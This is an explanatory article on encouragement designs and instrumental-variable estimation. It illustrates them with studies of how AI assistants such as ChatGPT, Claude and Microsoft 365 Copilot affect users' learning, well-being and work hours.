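# Encouragement designs and instrumental-variable estimates of how AI assistants affect their users

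## Why researchers randomise encouragement and not use

An encouragement design is an experiment in which researchers randomly choose whom to encourage to do something, then leave everyone free to do it or not. The encouragement may be a reminder, a free subscription or a sum of money. Medical researchers have used the design to study vaccines, and political scientists have used it to study voting. It suits research on AI assistants, the chatbots and built-in tools that run on large language models, because people decide for themselves whether to use one and researchers can seldom control that choice for long. Researchers usually analyse these experiments with instrumental-variable methods, which come from econometrics. These methods use the effect of the encouragement on people's outcomes to estimate the effect of the activity itself, at least for the people who took it up because they were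 encouraged.

### Two outcomes for each person

Suppose a student would finish a statistics course with a grade of 70 if she used an assistant all term, and 66 if she didn't. Statisticians call these two grades the student's potential outcomes, and write the first as Y(1) and the second as Y(0). The effect of the assistant on this student is Y(1) − Y(0), or 4 points. The same definition applies to other outcomes, such as a person's loneliness or an office worker's hours.

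Nobody can observe both numbers, since the student takes the course only once. Researchers therefore estimate average effects over many people, which still requires a believable estimate of the outcomes that didn't happen. If a researcher could assign use of the assistant by coin flip, the students without it would provide that estimate, because only chance would decide who was in each group.

The notation also requires that one person's outcome not depend on whether other people use the assistant. Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000) make this assumption in *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*, while conceding that it is undesirably strong for an infectious disease, because one person's flu shot also protects the people around them. The assumption can fail for assistants too. Classmates share notes that a chatbot wrote, and someone who gives up a chatbot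 may start asking friends the same questions, which changes the friends' days as well.

### Comparing users with non-users

The obvious shortcut is to compare people who use assistants with people who do not. A little algebra shows what that comparison contains:

(mean outcome of users) − (mean outcome of non-users)
= [mean Y(1) of users − mean Y(0) of users] + [mean Y(0) of users − mean Y(0) of non-users]

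Survey data give only the sum of the two brackets. The first is the average effect of the assistant on the people who use it. The second, usually called selection bias, is the difference there would have been between the two groups even if the assistant had never existed.

In some surveys the second bracket is probably large. University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults, in which those who put health questions to tools such as ChatGPT had 52% greater odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46% greater odds for depression. Anxious people have more reason to ask about their health, and the university cautioned that the findings do not show that AI use causes either condition. This problem is greater in the survey described in PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026),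 where Americans aged 18 to 24 who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health were more likely to screen positive for depression or anxiety. People with either condition have more reason to seek such help, so we would expect this difference even if chatbots had no effect on mental health.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistant, surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It published the results on 2 December in *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026). A News reported that time spent with Claude, the number of conversations and the length of time since joining had almost no relationship with well-being. How people approached AI was more strongly related to it. According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, using AI on purpose rather than out of habit correlated with self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), confidence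 in one's capabilities (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17).

The correlation between intentional AI use and well-being does not show that deliberate use improves well-being. People who know themselves well may be better at making their habits deliberate, or more willing to describe them that way. Age alone could also produce some of the correlation, even if neither affected the other, because younger participants reported both lower well-being and less intentional use. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they could not determine from an observational study which of the two influences the other, or whether some third factor influences both.

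The near-zero result for time spent is just as hard to interpret. If people use Claude more when life is going badly, and Claude helps them somewhat, the two bracketed terms have opposite signs and can cancel. The result is therefore compatible with a real benefit, but it is equally compatible with harm if contented people use the assistant more.

Surveying the same people twice can show how they changed, but not whether Claude caused the change. Average confidence in one's capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale over the six months, and by 0.27 points among participants aged 18 to 24. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which could also affect their confidence. Diario TI's *Anthropic*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that the study had no comparison group of people who do not use Claude. The participants were also paid volunteers, only 28% of them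 completed the follow-up, and those who had cut their use dropped out more often. Anthropic is preparing a study of young people that will include non-users for comparison, but people who avoid Claude will still differ from people who choose it, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

### Why researchers seldom assign use outright

Randomly assigning use would make the second bracket zero on average, and this is quite feasible over short periods. A laboratory can give half its participants a chatbot for an hour-long writing task and have the other half write without one. Studying grades over a term or loneliness over several weeks is harder, because participants go home and researchers cannot control whether they use a chatbot there.

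The control group is harder to manage than the treatment group. Capable assistants are free, and a student who finds one blocked on the university network can open it on a phone. Many employees now rely on assistants for their daily work, so an employer that withdrew them from a random half of the staff would lose output. A university may lack the authority to restrict what students use at home, and even where it has some, withholding a study aid from half a class invites complaints about fairness. Nor can researchers make people in the treatment group use an assistant in earnest, since participants can leave a licence unused for months.

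Medical researchers faced the ethical form of this obstacle long ago. Health officials already recommended the flu vaccine for high-risk adults, so a conventional trial would have meant withholding it from people who were supposed to get it. Hirano and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to raise vaccination in one group and leave the other to its usual care. More generally, Imai (2021) explains in *Noncompliance in Randomized Experiments* that when ethics or logistics prevent researchers from forcing a treatment on people, they can randomise the encouragement to take it.

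The distinction between the two kinds of trial is blurry in practice. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to block more than thirty assistants for two weeks, which is about as close to controlling use as anyone outside a laboratory is likely to come. Even so, they could recruit only people who would accept $40 a week to abstain.

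Several levers can shift use, and each acts on different people.

| What researchers randomise | Whose use it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| A message recommending the assistant | People who are open to using it but had not thought of it or got round to it |
| Training | People who lacked the skill or confidence to start |
| A free licence | People who were held back by price, or by the lack of an approved tool at work |
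| A payment to use | People who are indifferent or mildly reluctant, and for whom the money outweighs the bother |
| A payment to stop | Existing users who can spare the assistant at the price on offer |

The right-hand column matters for what a study can claim. A message will hardly affect someone who already uses an assistant every day, and a payment to stop cannot affect someone who never started. In defending their own approach, Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that an experiment that introduces people to AI can measure only its effects on new adopters. Two sound trials of the same assistant could therefore get different results because one studied beginners and the other people with settled habits.

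### The instrument and the four types of participant

Whatever its form, the randomised encouragement serves as an instrument, meaning a variable that shifts use and that researchers assume affects the outcome only through use. Researchers then measure two differences between the encouraged and unencouraged groups. The first stage is the difference in use. The intention-to-treat effect, or ITT, is the difference in average outcomes, counting everyone in each group whether or not they used the assistant. Because the encouragement was assigned at random, selection doesn't bias either difference.

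Participants fall into four types, according to whether they would use the assistant with and without encouragement. Always-takers use it in both cases, and never-takers use it in neither. Compliers use it only if encouraged. Defiers use it only if not encouraged, such as an employee who resents the manager's email and stops using the chatbot.

In an invented example, a university emails a random half of a large course to recommend an assistant. Using the assistant raises any student's grade by 4 points, the email affects grades only by getting students to use the assistant, and the course contains no defiers.

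| Type | Students per 100 | Uses it without the email | Uses it with the email | Mean grade without the email | Mean grade with the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 30 | Yes | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| Compliers | 20 | No | Yes | 66 | 70 |
| Never-takers | 50 | No | No | 72 | 72 |
| Defiers | 0 | Yes | No | – | – |
| Whole group | 100 | 30% | 50% | 67.2 | 68.0 |

The first stage is 20 percentage points and the ITT is 0.8 of a grade point. The ITT is small because only a fifth of the students changed what they did, and it averages their gain over all the students.

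Among the students who received no email, the users are the always-takers, with a mean of 60, and the non-users are the compliers and never-takers, with a combined mean of about 70.3. A survey of this group would therefore show users scoring about 10 points lower than non-users, even though the assistant helps every user. The always-takers are struggling students who would have averaged 56 without the assistant, so the first bracket in the earlier algebra is +4 and the second is about −14.3.

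A real researcher can't see the column of types, because each student is observed either with the email or without it, never both. Someone who received the email and uses the assistant may be a complier or an always-taker. Someone who received no email and does not use it may be a complier or a never-taker. If there are no defiers, a user without the email must be an always-taker, and a non-user with the email must be a never-taker. The researcher can then work out how many people there are of each type, but can't identify everyone's type. Imai reports estimated shares of 8.3% compliers, 31.1% always-takers and 60.6% never-takers in an experiment that encouraged people to vote in an August 2006 primary election, so the campaign changed the behaviour of about one person in twelve.

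Whether someone is a complier depends on the encouragement a study uses. The same student may ignore an email but respond to fifty dollars, which makes that student a never-taker when the instrument is the email and a complier when it is the payment. When a study instead pays people to stop using the assistant, the unpaid group is treated as the encouraged group, and a complier is someone who keeps using the assistant unless paid to stop.

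### From test preparation to flu shots

Researchers developed the design in educational testing. In a 1984 study, Donald Powers and Spencer Swinton examined whether self-study improved scores on the Graduate Record Examinations, the American tests for admission to graduate school. They could not make candidates study or stop them from studying, so they sent preparation material to a random selection of candidates and urged them to use it. In 1988, the statistician Paul Holland used their study as his example when he analysed encouragement designs in terms of potential outcomes.

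In the best-known medical example, McDonald and colleagues randomly assigned some physicians at a primary-care practice attached to an urban teaching hospital to receive a computer-generated reminder whenever a patient with an appointment was eligible for a flu shot. The experiment ran from 1978 to 1980, and they published the results in 1992. Hirano and colleagues later reanalysed the records of 2,893 patients from 1980, a year with a severe epidemic.

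In the reminder group, 30.7% of patients got the shot, compared with 19.0% in the other group, so the first stage is 11.7 percentage points. Over the winter, 7.8% of the reminder group and 9.2% of the other group went into hospital with respiratory problems. The ITT is a reduction of 1.4 percentage points, which is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level.

Comparing patients in the same records by whether they had the shot is misleading, because physicians were giving it to the people most likely to fall ill. Patients who had the shot were two years older on average, and 34.3% of them had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a serious lung condition, against 26.4% of the others. The vaccine therefore looks useless on this comparison, with 8.4% of patients who had it going into hospital and 8.5% of those who did not. The reminder group and the rest hardly differed in age (65.4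 against 65.0 years) or lung disease (27.7% against 29.0%), as expected when reminders are assigned at random.

The 1.4 points measure the effect of the reminder. McDonald and colleagues thought the extra vaccinations were the most likely explanation, but Hirano and colleagues argued that these data give very little support for that conclusion. Estimating the effect of use from the effect of encouragement requires further assumptions. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist set these out in 1994, and with Donald Rubin in 1996, and showed that under them the ratio of the ITT to the first stage can be interpreted as an average effect on compliers.

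## The average effect on people whose use changes

Suppose a university emails a random half of its students to recommend an assistant. Of the students who get the email, 60% use the assistant, and the group's mean test score is 52. Of the others, 40% use it, and their group's mean is 51. The ITT is 1 point and the first stage is 20 percentage points. If none of the students are defiers, 40% are always-takers, 40% are never-takers and 20% are compliers.

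Let a, n and c stand for these three shares. Let A1 be the always-takers' mean score with the assistant, N0 the never-takers' mean without it, and C1 and C0 the compliers' means with and without it. Then:

mean score with the email = a·A1 + c·C1 + n·N0
mean score without the email = a·A1 + c·C0 + n·N0
ITT = c·(C1 − C0)

The always-takers use the assistant in both groups, so a·A1 is in both lines and drops out of the difference. The never-takers use it in neither group, so their term drops out too. The first stage is (a + c) − a, or c. Dividing the ITT by the first stage leaves C1 − C0, the average effect of the assistant on compliers. Here that effect is 1 / 0.20, or 5 points.

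The assistant may help or harm the always-takers a great deal. Their scores cancel only because the email doesn't change what they do, so the experiment can't measure the assistant's effect on them. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called the result a local average treatment effect, or LATE, because it applies only to the people whose behaviour the instrument changes.

### What the calculation assumes

| Assumption | Meaning in the example | What goes wrong without it |
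|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Chance alone decides who gets the email | The two groups may contain different shares of each type, or stronger students of the same type, so the terms for always-takers and never-takers don't cancel |
| No interference | Nobody's use or score depends on who else got the email | If compliers without the email read classmates' chatbot notes, C0 is no longer a score without the assistant |
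| Relevance | The email changes some students' use | c is zero, and nobody can divide by it |
| Exclusion restriction | The email affects scores only by changing use | Always-takers and never-takers may score differently with the email, so their terms leave a remainder, and the compliers' gain includes the email's own effect |
| Monotonicity | There are no defiers | The ITT gains a fourth term, and the first stage no longer equals c |

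Researchers can ensure random assignment by running the draw properly, and they can check relevance by comparing use in the two groups, although a small first stage leads to large sampling error. They can limit interference by emailing whole classes, but this leaves fewer independent units to compare. The exclusion restriction is harder to establish because no comparison in the data can confirm it. Researchers have to argue for it from the email's contents and how people probably interpreted them.

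With random assignment and no interference, the ITT is a sound estimate of the effect of sending the email, regardless of how the email affected people or how many did the opposite of what it encouraged. The remaining assumptions are needed only to estimate the effect of use.

### The same estimate from a regression

Published studies usually estimate the complier average effect with two-stage least squares. The first stage regresses use on encouragement, which gives predicted use of 0.4 for every student without the email and 0.6 for every student with it. The second stage regresses scores on predicted use. Because predicted use takes only two values, the fitted line runs through a score of 51 at 0.4 and a score of 52 at 0.6. Its slope is 1 / 0.2, the same 5 points as before.

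Predicted use varies only because of the email, whereas actual use also depends on who the students are. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, illustrates the procedure with 100 simulated people. Treatment raises the outcome of 80 compliers from 0 to 50, while 10 never-takers have an outcome of 100 and 10 always-takers have an outcome of 0. Two-stage least squares gives an effect of 50, but a regression on the treatment people actually took would give 20, because the never-takers raise the average of the untreated.

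The regression version lets researchers add controls such as past grades, which make the estimate more precise. If effects differ between groups of students, the controls can also change how much weight each group gets in the average. Software calculates standard errors that account for both stages, while running the two regressions by hand gives the same slope but incorrect standard errors.

Converting the ITT into a complier effect adds no evidence that the assistant works. As EGAP points out, the complier effect is zero whenever the ITT is zero, so a test of one is a test of the other. The standard error of the complier effect is roughly the standard error of the ITT divided by the share of compliers, so a small share enlarges both the estimate and its uncertainty.

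### Allowing ChatGPT in a laboratory

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report both effects. In spring 2025 they gave undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They ran eight time slots with two computer labs in each, seated students at random, and then randomly chose which lab in each slot could use AI. Students in that lab had a ChatGPT account already open on the screen. In the other lab, proctors forbade AI and watched for its use. Everyone then took a five-question test without help, and a ten-question test about a week later.

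Permission raised the share of students who used the ChatGPT account from zero to 65.9%. The table gives the effects on test scores in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets.

| Test | Students | Effect of access (ITT) | Effect of use (compliers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 210 | 0.285 (0.123) | 0.408 (0.176) |
| About a week later | 205 | 0.213 (0.116) | 0.300 (0.166) |

On the same-day test, access raised the share of correct answers by 7.2 percentage points from a control average of 56.3%, and use raised it by 10.4 points. In a July 2026 draft, Contractor and Reyes had estimated these effects at 0.27 and 0.40 standard deviations.

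Dividing 0.285 by 0.659 gives 0.43, slightly more than the reported 0.408, which implies a first stage of about 0.70. The figures probably differ because the statistical procedure chooses control variables separately for each outcome. In both columns, the same-day estimate is about 2.3 times its standard error, as we would expect if the conversion only rescales the result.

Monotonicity is hardly in doubt in this experiment. Lee, Feller and Rabe-Hesketh (2023) note that there can be no defiers if nobody in the control group takes the treatment (*Instrumental Variables Analysis of Randomized Experiments with One-Sided Noncompliance*). Only about 1% of the Middlebury control students admitted to using AI, so the compliers are almost exactly the students who used ChatGPT when they had permission. The remaining 30% or so are never-takers.

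The same-day result probably overstates learning somewhat. Students with AI access were 9.6 percentage points more likely to report breaking the rules on that test, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain 17% to 22% of the gain. Nobody broke the rules on the later test, but the gain there was smaller and not significant at the 5% level. The standard errors treat students as independent, although a noisy room or a strict proctor would have affected everyone in a lab. Both groups studied for about the same time, so the experiment measures learning per half-hour. Students who use AI to finish coursework early could still learn less overall.

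### People who do the opposite

Outside a laboratory, people in the control group can usually open a chatbot whenever they like, so monotonicity becomes a real assumption about how people respond. In the voting experiment that Imai analyses, it means that contact from a canvasser never discourages anyone from voting. That seems reasonable, but it seems less safe to assume that a message telling people to use AI never makes anyone use it less. A writer who regards chatbots as a form of cheating might use one for small tasks, then stop on principle after repeated reminders from management. A student might take the university's email as a sign that it is monitoring AI use, and stop using chatbots.

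Suppose a share c of people are compliers, for whom the average effect of use is τc, and a share d are defiers, for whom it is τd. The encouragement starts the compliers and stops the defiers, so:

ITT = c·τc − d·τd
first stage = c − d
estimate = (c·τc − d·τd) / (c − d)

If 25% of people are compliers who gain 4 points and 5% are defiers who gain 8, the estimate is (1.0 − 0.4) / 0.20, or 3 points, which is less than either group gains. If instead 10% are defiers who gain 12 points, the estimate is about −1.3, and a researcher would conclude that the assistant does harm when it helps everyone whose use changed.

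Imai gives a formula for the bias, which in these symbols is (τc − τd)·d / (c − d). In the first example it comes to −4 × 0.05 / 0.20, or −1. The bias is zero if defiers gain as much from the assistant as compliers do. It is also smaller when the encouragement is strong. If the first stage were 60 percentage points, the same 5% of defiers would bias the estimate by a third of a point.

Researchers can't detect defiers from the size of the first stage, because 25% compliers and 5% defiers produce the same 20-point difference in use as 20% compliers alone. They can check whether encouragement lowers use in groups such as people who said beforehand that they distrust AI. A fall in use would be evidence of defiers, but a rise would not rule them out, because compliers in the group could outnumber them.

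Outcome data can also be used to check the assumptions. If they hold, the people who use the assistant in the emailed group are always-takers and compliers, while those who use it in the other group are only always-takers. For any range of scores, the proportion of the emailed group who both use the assistant and score in that range should be at least as large as the same proportion in the other group. A clear shortfall means that some assumption has failed, though it may be the exclusion restriction rather than the assumption that there are no defiers. Kowalski's *Counting Defiers* develops estimators for the number of defiers from a model of the randomisation itself. The easiest way to avoid defiers is probably to choose an encouragement that people can ignore without resentment, such as a free licence.

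### Describing people nobody can point to

At Middlebury, anyone in the AI lab who used ChatGPT was almost certainly a complier, although nobody can say which control students would have used it. When people can use the assistant in both groups, a researcher can't pick out a single complier in either. Their average scores are still recoverable. Suppose the university in the opening example sees these results:

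| Students | Share of their group | Mean score | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, use the assistant | 60% | 48 | Always-takers and compliers |
| Email, don't use it | 40% | 58 | Never-takers |
| No email, use the assistant | 40% | 42 | Always-takers |
| No email, don't use it | 60% | 57 | Compliers and never-takers |

Always-takers average 42, so compliers who got the email must average (0.60 × 48 − 0.40 × 42) / 0.20 = 60. Never-takers average 58, so compliers who didn't get it must average (0.60 × 57 − 0.40 × 58) / 0.20 = 55. The difference is again 5 points, but the researcher now also knows that, without the assistant, compliers would average 3 points less than never-takers.

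Subtraction can also show what share of compliers had a given characteristic before the experiment. If first-year students make up 30% of users in the emailed group and 20% of users in the other, they make up (0.60 × 30% − 0.40 × 20%) / 0.20, or 50%, of compliers. The university can calculate this share even though it can't identify individual compliers.

An email and a payment can have different compliers, so their estimates can differ greatly and both be correct. Suppose that 10% of students have never thought of using the assistant and would gain 6 points from it, while another 30% find it tiresome and would gain 1 point. An email gets only the first group to use the assistant, so the complier effect is 6 points. A $50 payment gets both groups to use it, so the complier effect is (0.10 × 6 + 0.30 × 1) / 0.40, or 2.25 points.

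Using a randomised email and a randomised payment as instruments in one regression requires a stronger form of monotonicity than using either alone. Suppose one student responds only to the email and another only to the payment. Switching the university from emails to payments would make the first student stop using the assistant and the second start, which this condition rules out. Mogstad, Torgovitsky and Walters (2019), in *The Causal Interpretation of Two-Stage Least Squares with Multiple Instrumental Variables*, show that with several instruments the usual condition can hold only if people choose in effectively the same way. It is safer to compare each encouragement with the control group separately.

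### Whether the effect is worth knowing

In a 2008 lecture on foreign aid, published as *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* (2010), the economist Angus Deaton questioned whether an estimate that depends on the encouragement is useful. In his example, the World Bank wants to know whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities, and the instrument is whether a city was designated an infrastructure zone. The resulting estimate is the average effect in cities that built a station because of the designation. Deaton sees no general reason why the Bank or the Chinese government should care about those cities in particular. He thinks researchers should decide which effect they want to estimate before they look for a method, but here the choice of instrument determines which effect they estimate.

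Deaton accepts that the estimate is local, but objects that it averages over cases nobody described in advance and treats differences in effects as a technical nuisance when they are what needs explaining. The Middlebury experiment somewhat supports his objection. Of the students who used ChatGPT, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. On the later test, the students who worked with it scored 0.24 standard deviations above the control group, and those who had it do the work scored 0.24 below. A student would surely rather know about that difference than about the average of 0.30.

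But the difference is also much weaker evidence, because Contractor and Reyes randomised permission to use the chatbot, and students chose how to use it. Those who handed over the whole task may have been less interested in learning anyway, and there were only about six of them. Explaining why effects vary often means comparing groups that weren't randomly assigned, at least until another experiment randomises how people use the assistant.

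Deaton also restates James Heckman's argument that people often decide whether to take a treatment by how much they expect to gain. If keen users already have the assistant because it helps them most, compliers will gain less than always-takers, and never-takers may gain least. The Middlebury students don't fit this pattern especially well. The best predictor of using ChatGPT in the lab was frequent use for academic work, and students who saw greater benefits in AI were not significantly more likely to use it. Control students also thought AI would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, far more than the estimated 3.9-point effect of access. People who misjudge their gains this badly are unlikely to sort themselves by how much they actually gain, although effects could still differ between the three groups for other reasons.

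In *Comparing IV With Structural Models*, Heckman and Urzua (2010) start from a rule they call Marschak's Maxim, which says to choose an estimator for its ability to answer a well-posed economic question with minimal assumptions. They favour structural models, which describe how people choose and what follows from each choice. The advantage of these models is clearest when people have more than two options. In 2021 lecture notes, they give the example of someone who may drop out of high school, graduate, or take an equivalency certificate called the GED. An instrument that moves people into one of these states may draw them from both of the others, and the IV estimate then mixes the effects of the two changes. Students who don't use an assistant likewise have several alternatives, such as asking a tutor, searching the web or giving up.

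Guido Imbens replied to both papers in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2009). He accepts that the complier effect is often not what researchers set out to estimate, but argues that it may be all they can estimate credibly. He discusses a study by Joshua Angrist that used the Vietnam-era draft lottery to estimate the effect of military service on earnings. Men whom the army would have rejected on medical grounds are never-takers. Researchers cannot observe what these men would earn after serving, so any estimate of the effect on them must rest on an assumption. The data can be used to estimate the average effect on men who served because of the lottery, which is the effect the government would need to know if it wanted to compensate men for being drafted.

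Imbens would report the complier effect and keep any extrapolation separate, so readers can see which part rests on stronger assumptions. He also expects policymakers to combine studies. A state considering smaller classes could learn something from experiments in Tennessee and from natural variation in Israel and Connecticut, even though it couldn't answer its question directly from any one of them. Deaton revised his paper in response but stood by his arguments.

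I think Imbens makes the stronger argument about which conclusions a single experiment can support, but Deaton is right that researchers should say which people their estimate describes.

Many papers with instrumental-variable estimates have not said that the effect they estimate is a local one. Peter Aronow and Allison Carnegie reviewed 34 such articles in two leading political science journals, and only two said so, according to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog.

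The ITT is more useful than the complier effect for some decisions. Contractor and Reyes argue that it may be the relevant number for policy, because a college can permit AI but can't make students use it. Deaton also prefers to look directly at how the outcome varies with the instrument. If the university in the example is deciding whether to email everyone, it can use the finding that the email raises the average score by 1 point, and the complier effect adds nothing. But the ITT generalizes poorly. If most students already use the assistant next year, the email will lead fewer of them to start and the ITT will shrink, even if the assistant is as helpful as before. A student deciding whether to use the assistant needs to know the effect of using it, preferably for people like her.

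### Effects on everyone else

Estimating the average effect on all students requires assumptions about how always-takers would score without the assistant and how never-takers would score with it, since the experiment shows neither. The most cautious approach is to consider every possible value. If scores run from 0 to 100, never-takers, who average 58 without the assistant, could average anything from 0 to 100 with it, so the effect on them lies between −58 and 42 points. Always-takers average 42 with the assistant and could average anything from 0 to 100 without it, which gives the same range. Combining these ranges with the compliers' effect of 5 points puts the average effect on all students between −45.4 and 34.6 points.

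Bounds this wide are valid but of little use to a university, and they can obscure what the experiment did establish. Imbens describes a drug trial in which the bounds on the average effect on survival run from −25 to 25 percentage points. Those bounds are compatible both with a drug that lowers compliers' survival by 12.5 points and with one that raises it by 12.5, a difference that would matter to a doctor.

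Further assumptions narrow the range. *How to Examine External Validity Within an Experiment* (Kowalski, 2018) uses an invented example in which a health insurer mails a brochure about a wellness plan with free gym membership. Enrolment is 60% with the brochure and 25% without it. The plan lowers compliers' monthly costs from $430 to $380, while never-takers' costs are $490. Neither the $430 nor the $490 includes any effect of the plan, so healthier people are more willing to enrol. If that pattern continues, always-takers' costs would be at most $430 without the plan. Their costs are $452 with it, so the plan would raise them by at least $22.

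The insurer can check the pattern against body mass index, which averages 21.6 among always-takers, 24.4 among compliers and 28.6 among never-takers. A plausible explanation for the extra cost is that always-takers were already paying for a gym. If the insurer offered the plan elsewhere without the brochure, it would enrol mainly people like the always-takers and lose money, even though the experiment found a saving.

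The same reasoning helps the university a little. Compliers would average 55 without the assistant and never-takers 58, so weaker students seem more inclined to use it. If always-takers would average no more than 55 without it, the assistant lowers their scores by at most 13 points. Their average effect then lies between −13 and 42 points, a range that still includes both harm and a large benefit.

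Another approach assumes that people with similar characteristics respond similarly. *Never Too Late Part 2* (Bellemare, 2012) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Aronow and Carnegie that proposes a simple way to estimate the average effect on everyone. The method gives extra weight to people whose characteristics make them unlikely to be compliers. In two published political science experiments, the result differed considerably from the complier effect. The method fails if compliers and never-takers with the same age, grades and habits would still gain different amounts, for instance because they differ in patience.

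Economists can organise these assumptions using marginal treatment effects. This approach ranks students from the most to the least willing to use the assistant, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the email, everyone up to position 40 uses it, and the email extends use to position 60. The marginal treatment effect is the average effect on students at a given position, who are on the verge of using the assistant when use reaches that level. The complier effect of 5 is the average of these effects between positions 40 and 60. Kowalski notes that this ranking assumes no more than the LATE does, so economists on both sides of the dispute can use it.

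If average scores change linearly with position, we can also estimate the effects on always-takers and never-takers. With the assistant, the average is 42 for always-takers (midpoint 20) and 60 for compliers (midpoint 50), which extrapolates to 78 for never-takers (midpoint 80). Without it, the average is 55 for compliers and 58 for never-takers, which extrapolates to 52 for always-takers. On these figures, the assistant lowers always-takers' average score by 10 points and would raise never-takers' by 20. That would be an important finding if true, but each line is drawn through only two points, which a straight line always fits, so the data could not have contradicted the assumption of linearity.

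More levels of encouragement would let researchers check the lines against more data. Suppose a university randomly offered students nothing, $10 or $50 to use the assistant, and 40%, 50% and 75% of them did so, respectively. It could then estimate one average effect for positions 40 to 50 and another for positions 50 to 75, and see whether gains rise or fall as more reluctant students use the assistant. It would still have to extrapolate to students beyond position 75. Imbens explains that finding the average effect on everyone without assuming a shape for the line requires some encouragement that brings use close to zero and another that brings it close to 100%.

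## What counts as using an assistant

Use varies in degree, although the examples so far have mostly treated it as yes or no. One employee might ask a chatbot a single question in six months, while another drafts every email with it. A researcher who wants to divide the ITT by the first stage therefore has to decide how much use counts. This decision doesn't affect the ITT, but it changes the first stage and can make the estimated effect of use several times larger.

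### The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams, Word and other office programs. Microsoft ran the trial with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences at the time, and agreed to allocate at least 50 of them at random among workers it had recruited for the study. Half of the 7,137 workers received a licence, which they did not have to use, and the rest kept their existing tools. Most firms kept to the assignment for about six months, while Microsoft's software recorded what both groups did but not the content of their work.

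Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.65 hours a week on email. Dillon and colleagues compared the change in each licensed worker's hours with the change among control workers at the same firm. Access to Copilot reduced email time by 1.29 hours a week, with a standard error of 0.19. It also added 1.44 hours of concentration time, defined as stretches of at least half an hour in the working day without Outlook. Workers replied to about as many email threads as before, and their time in meetings did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can reorganise their own inboxes, but need agreement from coworkers to change meetings, and few of those coworkers had Copilot.

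Over 90% of the workers assigned a licence used Copilot at least once. On average they used it in 41% of the weeks, and only 1.6% used it every week. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another.

To estimate the effect of use, Dillon and colleagues counted workers as users if they used Copilot in at least half the weeks. By this definition, use reduced email time by 3.56 hours a week, 31% of the average before the trial. Dividing the ITT of 1.29 hours by 3.56 gives a first stage of about 0.36, so the licences moved roughly 36% of workers over the cut-off. Other cut-offs give very different estimates from the same ITT.

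| Who counts as a user | Approximate first stage | Email hours saved per week |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who used Copilot at least once | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| Anyone who used it in at least half the weeks | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Anyone who used it every week | 0.016 | 81 |

The first and last rows assume that no control worker used Copilot, but some obtained licences, so the true first stages would be somewhat smaller. The last figure comes from the same calculation as the other two, but it is absurd for people who spent less than 12 hours a week on email.

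### Why a cut-off inflates the estimate

When "use" is defined as using Copilot in at least half the weeks, a worker who uses it in 45% of them counts as a non-user. If her licence still saves her time, the exclusion restriction fails, because the licence changes her email hours without changing her recorded use. The ITT estimate includes her savings even though the first stage doesn't count her use.

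A simple version has two levels of use, light and regular. Suppose that nobody uses the assistant without a licence, and that licences turn a share m of workers into light users and a share r into regular users. Light users save L hours a week and regular users save R. If the researcher counts only regular users:

ITT = m·L + r·R
first stage = r
estimate = (m·L + r·R) / r = R + (m / r)·L

The estimate exceeds the regular users' true saving by (m / r)·L. In the Copilot trial, r is about 0.36 and m about 0.90 − 0.36, or 0.54, so m / r is 1.5. Each hour that light users save therefore adds an hour and a half to the apparent saving of regular users. Solving for R shows what the trial's ITT implies under different assumptions about light users:

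| If light users save | Regular users save |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 0.5 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1.0 hour | 2.1 hours |
| 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours |

If light users lose no time and save no more than regular users do, regular users save between 1.4 and 3.6 hours a week. The published estimate of 3.56 hours is at the top of that range and is correct only if light users save nothing on average. The standard error does not account for this assumption. The estimate is about eight times its standard error, and would look just as precise if most of it came from light users.

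Marshall (2016) named the problem in *Coarsening Bias* and found a case of it in research on schooling. In 1947, Britain raised the school leaving age from 14 to 15, which kept students in school an average of 0.61 years longer but raised the share who completed high school by only 15 percentage points. Using the reform as an instrument, Marshall estimates that each extra year of school made people 11 percentage points more likely to vote Conservative later in life. When he instead measured schooling by whether people had completed high school, the estimate rose to 46 points. Many students had stayed an extra year without finishing, and his second calculation counted any change in their votes as an effect on those who finished.

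Marshall aims to estimate the effect of the step across the cut-off, which is R − L in the Copilot example. If light users save one hour and regular users save 2.1, that step saves 1.1 hours, less than a third of the 3.6 that the ratio gives. Andresen and Huber (2021), in *Instrument-based estimation with binarised treatments*, prefer to estimate the whole effect on people who cross the cut-off, which here is R. The ratio gives that effect if the instrument moves everyone who responds to it from below the cut-off to above it, or if the changes in use among those who respond without crossing it have no effect on average.

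Andresen and Huber also propose a test. If everyone who responds crosses the chosen cut-off, the first stage must not rise as the researcher moves the cut-off away from that point in either direction. The Copilot trial clearly fails, with a first stage of about 0.9 for any use and 0.36 for use in half the weeks. The 3.56-hour figure therefore depends on light use having no average effect on email. A study can pass this test and still have the problem, because people who cross different levels of use can offset each other in the first stages.

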